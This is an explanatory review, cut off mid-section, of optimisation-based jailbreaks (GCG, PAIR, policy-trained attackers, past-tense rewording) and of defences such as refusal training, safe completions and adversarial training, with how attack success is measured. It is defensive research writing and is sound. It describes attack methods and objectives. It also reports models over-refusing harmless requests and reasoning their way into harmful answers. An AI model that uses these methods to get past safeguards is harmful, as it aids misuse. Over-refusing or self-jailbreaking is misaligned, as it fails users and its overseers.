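# Defences against optimisation-based jailbreaks, and what attack papers leave out about mitigation

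## What is an optimisation-based jailbreak, and where can a defence act?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the earliest ones by hand, usually by framing the request as role-play. An optimisation-based jailbreak comes from an automated search, in which a program proposes a prompt, measures how close it came to working, and uses the measurement to propose a better one. A defence has to withstand hundreds or thousands of these attempts, each informed by the last, which is much harder than blocking prompts already in circulation.

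### Tokens, gradients and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers. The intermediate values that each layer produces are called activations.

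Training sets the model's weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, and compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. They then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Pre-training does this on enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers usually fine-tune on example answers first, then collect human comparisons between answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for the sort of answer people preferred.

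Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It makes a refusal very probable and a helpful answer very improbable, but still possible. An optimisation-based jailbreak searches for an input that makes the helpful answer more probable.

### What a gradient-based attack minimises

An attacker with the weights can turn the training machinery around, holding the weights fixed and asking how the loss would change if the prompt changed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known attack of this type, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and most defence papers still test against it. GCG leaves the harmful request $x$ as it is, adds a string of tokens $s$, and looks for the $s$ that minimises

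$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, s, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is a short opening of $T$ tokens that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with that opening. It is about 6.9 when the opening has a probability of 0.001, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and zero when the opening is certain.

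Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the reply rather than the harmful answer itself because they wanted one suffix that works on many requests, and a fixed answer would fit only one. Fixing the answer would also be needlessly strict, since a harmful answer could be worded in many ways. They hoped that a model which has started to comply would continue. The opening restates the request to guard against a suffix that simply replaces the harmful request with a harmless one.

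The objective is a fairly loose proxy for a harmful reply because it covers only the first few tokens. It does not distinguish a harmful reply from one that opens agreeably and then contains nothing useful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) tries to fix this by scoring the whole reply. If a judge $h$ gives reply $y$ to harmful goal $b$ a score between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for the prompt $p$ with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_M(\cdot \mid p)}[h(b,y)]$, where $P_M$ is the target model's distribution over replies. This is closer to what an attacker wants, but the model samples its reply token by token and gradients do not pass through that sampling, so the attacker needs another way to search for the prompt.

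Gradients are also hard to use on text because they describe tiny changes, while a token can only be replaced with a different token. Trying every suffix is impossible, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow roughly $10^{90}$ strings. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to test, and needs about a quarter of a million queries per suffix. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, contrast this with image classifiers, where gradient attacks could generally break any undefended model. Automated attacks on language models are typically much less successful, so a defence's good score may reflect a weak attack.

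### Attackers that train, and attackers that only try again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes automated attacks as one loop with four steps: propose, score, select and update. The attacks differ mainly in what the update step changes, which in GCG is the text added to the prompt.

A policy-based attack trains a second language model, the policy, to write the prompts. The policy proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge (usually a third model) scores the reply for harm. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of prompt that scored well. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. *All you need to break LLMs* trains its attacker on pairs of better and worse prompts, a method closely related to reinforcement learning that gets more use out of each reply. Its budget is 512 replies per request.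 That many queries can be worthwhile, because the trained attacker also worked on requests outside its training set and on models it had never queried.

A third kind of attack uses an attacker model whose weights never change. The model revises its prompt after reading its own failed attempts and the target's replies, so what it learns is kept only in the conversation. The standard example is PAIR, the method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between prompt search and trained attacker policies.

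### What access each attack needs

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. At the second level, the attacker can only send prompts, but receives output scores (the probabilities of candidate tokens) along with the text. At the third, the attacker can also only send prompts, and receives only the text.

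Gradient-based attacks need the weights of either the target or a similar model. Policy-based attacks and PAIR-style search need only the target's replies and a judge supplied by the attacker. Other attacks use output scores but don't need weights. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used random search to raise the reported probability of a compliant first token, which is GCG's objective without the gradient. For Claude models, which did not report scores, they reused prompts found on other models or used an interface feature that let them write the start of the reply, and they succeeded on every request.

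Reusing a prompt in this way is called transfer, and it means that gradient-based attacks can work even on models whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT figures were high because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A later paper, *All you need to break LLMs*, describes the transfer of gradient-based attacks as generally low. Attacks that use a language model to find prompts are probably a greater threat to closed models today than gradient-based attacks.

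### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Both work because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text.

Sources use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) calls jailbreaking the "direct" form of prompt injection. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for any case where the user's instructions compete with the developer's, whatever the aim, and reserves "jailbreak" for getting round restrictions on output.

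The difference has practical consequences. A defence against prompt injection can mark off the untrusted material and tell the model to treat it as data, but in a jailbreak the entire message is untrusted. Bayoumi and colleagues tried several injection defences on jailbreaks and concluded that one family of them gives no protection. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, one member of that family left attack success at exactly the undefended 34.0%. (On Llama-3.1-8B the same defence brought it down from 21.7% to 12.3%, which sits awkwardly with their verdict.)

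Evidence about prompt injections may not apply to jailbreaks, and vice versa. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a policy-based attacker trained at very large scale, but its attacks are mainly prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences but tested only two of them on jailbreaks.

### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts, as scored by a stated judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. A request that yields a harmful answer in one of fifty attempts therefore counts the same as one that yields a harmful answer in all fifty.

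The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a prompt works with probability $p$ on each try, it works at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a prompt that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. The figure 392 comes from an earlier paper that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, but allowed its own method 392 replies per request and GCG one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each with highly random sampling, and got a success rate of 0.83. The rate is that high partly because many of the requests, they say, are not really harmful.

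The judge matters as much. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful whenever the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so even gibberish counted as a jailbreak. Model judges are better, but *All you need to break LLMs* compared them with human raters and found that they can overstate success by up to 213%, or more than threefold. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in ten will report a 10% success rate against a model that nobody has broken. If the attacker gets ten tries and the judge's errors are independent, the reported rate rises to 65%.

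### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers use "adaptive attack" in two senses, and a reader who mixes them up will badly misjudge a defence.

The strict sense is the older one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that someone constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) has the same thing in mind when it speaks of "defense-in-the-loop" optimisation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, show what the redesign looks like for a detector that reads activations. They add a second term to the GCG loss:

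$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}$$

The first term is the loss given earlier. The second is low when the detector rates the prompt as harmless, and researchers must write a new one for each detector. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Papers use "adaptive" in different senses. In the loose sense, an attack is adaptive if it adjusts to the target model at all, and *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) lists plain GCG as adaptive. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the word for attacks fitted to a particular model and its interface, while Bayoumi and colleagues use it for an attacker who gets ten tries and reads the replies. *All you need to break LLMs* proposes the word "adapting" for attacks that use the target's signals without any redesign, which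 would reduce the confusion if other papers adopted it.

The difference in wording reflects a real disagreement about whether adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen image-classifier defences and concluded that they cannot. The 2026 paper's method assumes that they largely can, because the scores already carry information about the defence if the attacker's loop runs through the whole defended system. This seems right for a filter that the search can probe thousands of times, but it is less obvious for a defence whose weak point takes a person to spot. Until that is settled, it is safest to keep "adaptive" for the strict sense, particularly as Nasr and colleagues used redesigned attacks to get past most of the twelve defences they tested, after weaker tests had shown near-zero attack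 success.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can interrupt the attacker's loop at five places.

| Place | What the defender does | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tunes the model to refuse, or trains it on attacks (adversarial training) | Stays in the model until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Prompt | Screens, rewrites or marks off the request before the model answers | Anyone running a copy can leave it out |
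| Activations | Reads the model's internal values and blocks suspicious ones | Anyone running a copy can leave it out |
| Output | Checks the reply before releasing it | Anyone running a copy can leave it out |
| Further querying | Limits queries, hides output scores, monitors traffic, bans accounts | Does not apply to a private copy |

Training changes the probabilities that the attack tries to shift, while checks on the prompt, activations and output block suspicious exchanges without changing those probabilities. A blocked reply comes back as a refusal, which gives the attacker's search little information about how to improve its next attempt. All of these defences risk over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, because harmless and harmful requests can look alike. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them.

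Limits on querying make the attacker's search slower, more expensive or easier to detect. NIST lists identity checks, bans, query caps and withholding output scores among the options. Providers can also use batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. These measures don't affect a search that the attacker runs on a private copy of a similar model, because the provider sees only the finished prompt.

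An attacker can avoid most of the measures in the table if a model's weights are public. A company that hosts the model can still apply them all to its own service, but the attacker can download the model and skip the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that customer checks and misuse monitoring depend on the developer hosting the model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can trivially disable an add-on guard model. Training is the remaining defence, but it is fragile too. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the techniques meant to make open models resist tampering. Researchers are working on ways to make them harder to undo, and on encrypting weights so that a model runs only with authorisation, though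 nobody has yet demonstrated this encryption at the scale of the largest models.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model to stop refusing has little need for a jailbreak, so optimised prompts matter more for closed models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, away from the provider's monitoring.

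## Does refusal training withstand an optimised prompt?

Refusal training usually stops a plain harmful request, but it does much less against an optimised prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama 2 chat models of three sizes complied with at most 0.5% of direct requests, but GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter model, 28.0% against the 13-billion and 36.0% against the 70-billion, so the largest model was no more resistant than the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 7B complied with 7.0% of direct requests and 79.5% under GCG. These models date from 2023, and developers have since adopted methods that do better on many tests, though there is less evidence that they withstand a determined search.

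### What each form of training rewards

The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs a harmful request $x$ with a sample refusal $r$ and minimises $-\log p(r \mid x)$, which trains the model to reproduce the sample token by token.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, here a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, minimises

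$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(h \mid x)}{p_0(h \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from $p_0$. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. Because $\log p(h \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, making the first token of $h$ very unlikely lowers the loss as much as spreading the same reduction over the whole answer.

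In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scores the whole answer, but the model being trained learns only from answers it writes.

OpenAI trains its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, to refuse by teaching them the text of its safety policy. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that ordinary models fail partly because they must answer at once, and partly because they have to infer the rules from labelled examples. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It attaches the relevant policy text to each prompt, collects chains of thought that refer to the policy, and filters them with a reward model that is given the policy. It then deletes the policy from the prompts before fine-tuning on the results, so the model has to recall the rules. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning with the same reward model.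 OpenAI reports that o1 struck a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusals to "safe completions". Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, object that refusal training makes everything depend on the user's apparent intent. Two requests for the same dangerous detail can get opposite treatment if one sounds more innocent. Their model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, answer $i$ earns

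$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A seriously harmful answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in that. There, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on malicious ones. The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

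These prompts came from ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that search for a prompt. GCG's objective covers only the opening of the reply, so safe completion should, in principle, make it a poorer guide to whether the full reply will be harmful. Safe completion would make less difference to an attacker who scores the whole reply.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

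*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known explanation of why optimised prompts work. The paper found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's reply, and calls this shallow safety alignment.

The first piece of evidence is how uniform refusals are. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by what was refused, so safety training can make a model look safe just by making it more likely to open with a refusal.

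Qi and colleagues tested whether training takes this shortcut by running harmful answers through the trained and base models and comparing the models' next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

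The training methods explain why. People who write sample answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises it for continuing one.

This is the weakness that GCG's objective exploits. With $y^*$ the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, $x$ the request and $s$ the added text,

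$$P(\text{harmful reply}) \;\ge\; p(y^* \mid x, s)\,\times\, P(\text{harmful reply} \mid x, s, y^*)$$

Shallow training makes the first factor tiny and leaves the second large. GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of the first factor. Suppose the factors are 0.001 and 0.9, so this route to a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0009. If the search raises the first factor to 0.5 and the second stays the same, the probability rises to 0.45 without the attacker having to optimise the harmful content itself.

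The same weakness helps explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens.

As a simple repair, Qi and colleagues proposed training on "safety recovery examples", in which the reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Training minimises $-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$, where $x$ is the harmful request, $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. They set $k$ to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. They used 256 such examples, plus harmless instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

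| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

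The repair slightly reduced general quality, with the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair nearly eliminated the attack that supplies the opening, which is what the examples train against, but GCG still succeeded on almost one request in five. This is probably because the optimised text stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can affect later tokens as well as the opening. An attacker who knew about the repair could also optimise for a longer stretch of the answer.

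Later work has extended the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preferences in stages and compares the result with standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, average suppression across its models rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's activations at that marker separate harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than its activations at the surrounding text do.

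### How much of refusal depends on one direction?

Shallow alignment describes refusal in terms of output probabilities. Arditi and colleagues instead studied the internal activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A model's activations at any point are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This gave them candidate directions, from which they chose the most effective for each model.

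Removing the component of the activations along that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga. An attacker who has the weights can make the removal permanent, which costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the experiment most relevant to optimised prompts, Arditi and colleagues tested a single adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful instructions strongly activated the refusal direction, both on their own and with random text of the same length as the suffix added. The optimised suffix reduced activation to about the level of harmless instructions. It also shifted the attention of the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction from the request to the suffix. This is a plausible mechanism for GCG, but Arditi and colleagues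 acknowledge that one model and one suffix cannot establish it generally.

Later work found that more than one direction is involved in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found distinct directions for them. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that found whole families of directions able to control refusal, and work that separated the signal for "this is harmful" from the signal for "refuse". Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. In those cases, a defence that reads activations could still catch a request that the model has failed to refuse.

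### Simple rewordings

An attacker does not always need such precise control over the opening or the activations. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings per request and used GPT-4 to judge success. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. With a stricter judge, the GPT-4o rate was 65% instead of 88%. A single rewording was enough for 57% of requests on GPT-4o.

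By that stricter judge, GCG suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna succeeded on only 1% of requests against GPT-4o. The developer had apparently dealt with this known attack but not the much simpler past-tense one. Future-tense questions also worked, but less well, with a 61% success rate on GPT-4o by the GPT-4 judge. Past-tense questions were least successful in areas such as harassment and sexual content, where the vocabulary tends to reveal that a request is harmful. This fits *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which links refusal errors to models generalising too broadly from words and meanings.

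Developers can easily close the gap once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
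| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The harder problem is that nobody can list every rewording in advance, and an attacker model in a PAIR-style or policy-based search only has to find one that training did not cover. Training on generated attacks doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) say the weaknesses of models trained this way still include past-tense rewording and translation, and attribute this to poor coverage in the training data.

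### Training on the model's own confidence

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares refusal training methods under optimised attacks. The paper's own method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), needs no safety labels. It relies on the observation that models are more certain of their next token when refusing than when giving harmful help. SIRL measures this certainty by entropy, which is low when one token is clearly the most probable and high when many are plausible. On Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy per token was 0.477 for safe answers and 1.161 for harmful ones.

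SIRL turns this into a reward. For each prompt the model writes four answers, and an answer of $T$ tokens earns

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. Answers more confident than the average of their group become more likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Shen and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 unlabelled prompts. They compared SIRL with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The first test used 20 kinds of jailbreak, mostly prompts prepared on one model and reused on the others. The table converts their defence rates into average attack success rates.

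| Model | No extra training | Supervised | DPO | Reward model | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 13.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.1% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

The second test used GCG, PAIR and random search against the trained models. With SIRL, GCG never succeeded on the Llama models and succeeded on 3% to 6% of requests on the Qwen models, while PAIR succeeded on at most 11%. Random search also never succeeded on the Llama models with SIRL, but it succeeded on 11% to 29% of requests on the Qwen models. Supervised training did worst, and the attacks succeeded on 30% to 54% of requests. With DPO, GCG succeeded on at most 10%.

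These results suggest that the training method matters a great deal, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is always better. DPO came close to SIRL in the first test and beat reinforcement learning with a reward model on all four models. The supervised baseline may also be unusually poor. Supervised training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 77.6% to 31.8%, which suggests that it badly damaged the model.

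Shen and colleagues call the second set of attacks adaptive, but they are only loosely so, because the searches were run against the trained models without being redesigned for SIRL. SIRL makes refusals more certain, which raises GCG's starting loss and makes its usual search harder. It may do little to protect later tokens, because it trains only on answers the model writes, and a model that reliably refuses rarely writes a harmful opening to recover from.

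The reward doesn't check whether a request is harmful either, so a model could also earn it by confidently refusing everything. With longer training, the models occasionally refused harmless questions, so the researchers stopped training after 30 steps to limit the problem.

### Does reasoning make refusals sturdier?

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model that reasons before answering will recognise the purpose of a disguised request. Early evidence was mixed. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 84% of requests against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker.

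Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested the idea on four open reasoning models, with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought. It predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would refuse, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The first word predicted almost nothing. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations usually led to the same decision.

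Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Extra safety training had a similar limitation. One method, ThinkSafe, cut harmful compliance on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, STAR-1, cut over-refusal on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%.

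This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that o1 improved on both counts. Ri and colleagues studied moderately sized models and added safety methods other than OpenAI's, so larger closed models may reason better about safety. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought that looks careful as evidence that the model decided carefully.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that smaller models fine-tuned on larger models' policy-based reasoning kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When a prompt had produced a harmful answer, more than half of eight sampled answers were often safe. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by trying again. The researchers used it for defence by generating eight answers and choosing the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This cut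 attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it requires generating eight answers every time. Refusals can also weaken without any attack. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code may reason their way into answering harmful requests.

Optimised prompts have low success rates against some reasoning models. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains safety reasoning with rewards that a program can check, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests against the best model in the comparison and on 11% to 16% against the other three. These figures need careful interpretation because GCG was not designed for models that reason before answering. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains that computing gradients through a long chain of thought is impractical, so its tests optimise the prompt to produce an agreeable opening in place of the reasoning. A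 low success rate under that simplification may partly reflect a poorly fitted attack. PAIR and policy-based attacks avoid this problem because they need only the final reply.

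## How far does adversarial training with gradient-found attacks help?

Refusal training protects a model only against prompts similar to its training examples, and optimisation-based attacks search for prompts those examples don't cover. Adversarial training runs this search during training, so the model keeps learning from attacks on its latest version. On open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, this has often cut GCG's success rate from 70% or more to below 20%. It protects less reliably against other attacks, and most of the trained models refuse many more harmless requests than before.

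Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where it has a mixed record. Zou and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers almost never use the best defences of this kind, because they need too much computing, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and usually stop only a narrowly defined type of attack. Adversarial training has had the same problems in language models.

### One step of training against an attacker

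Ordinary training minimises the loss on examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $x$ is an input from the dataset $D$, $y$ is the correct output, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the change that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For an image classifier, $\Delta$ usually contains very small changes to the pixels. For a language model, it could contain every twenty-token string that can be added to a prompt. Many of the methods below differ mainly in their choice of $\Delta$.

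A training step for a language model starts with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The inner search looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)$$

The outer update then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and shifts the weights slightly to reduce

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)\;+\;\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*)\;-\;\log p_\theta(b\mid u)$$

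The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves usefulness by training on an ordinary request $u$ with a good answer $b$. Without it, the model could do very well on the first two terms by refusing everything. After the update the old attack may no longer work, so the next step has to search for a new one.

### R2D2 and the cost of the search

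Searching again with GCG takes a lot of compute. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each, so one suffix required 256,000 evaluations of the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts this at 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A training run that attacked eight prompts from scratch at each of 500 training steps would need more than 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

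*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* avoided this computation in 2023 by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues kept the search in training but continued it from saved prompts instead of restarting it at each step. Their method, R2D2, maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each training step draws eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and updates the weights. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training on the base version of Mistral 7B took 16 hours on eight A100s.

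GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. R2D2 also did better on every attack than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training may need several kinds of attack. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, the model scored 6.0, while Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5.

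R2D2 also had a larger problem, which that modest drop didn't reveal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused to tell a story when ordered to, but agreed when asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, so it seems to have learned partly to refuse requests based on their style.

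Standard benchmarks had not shown this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, while Zephyr refused none.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

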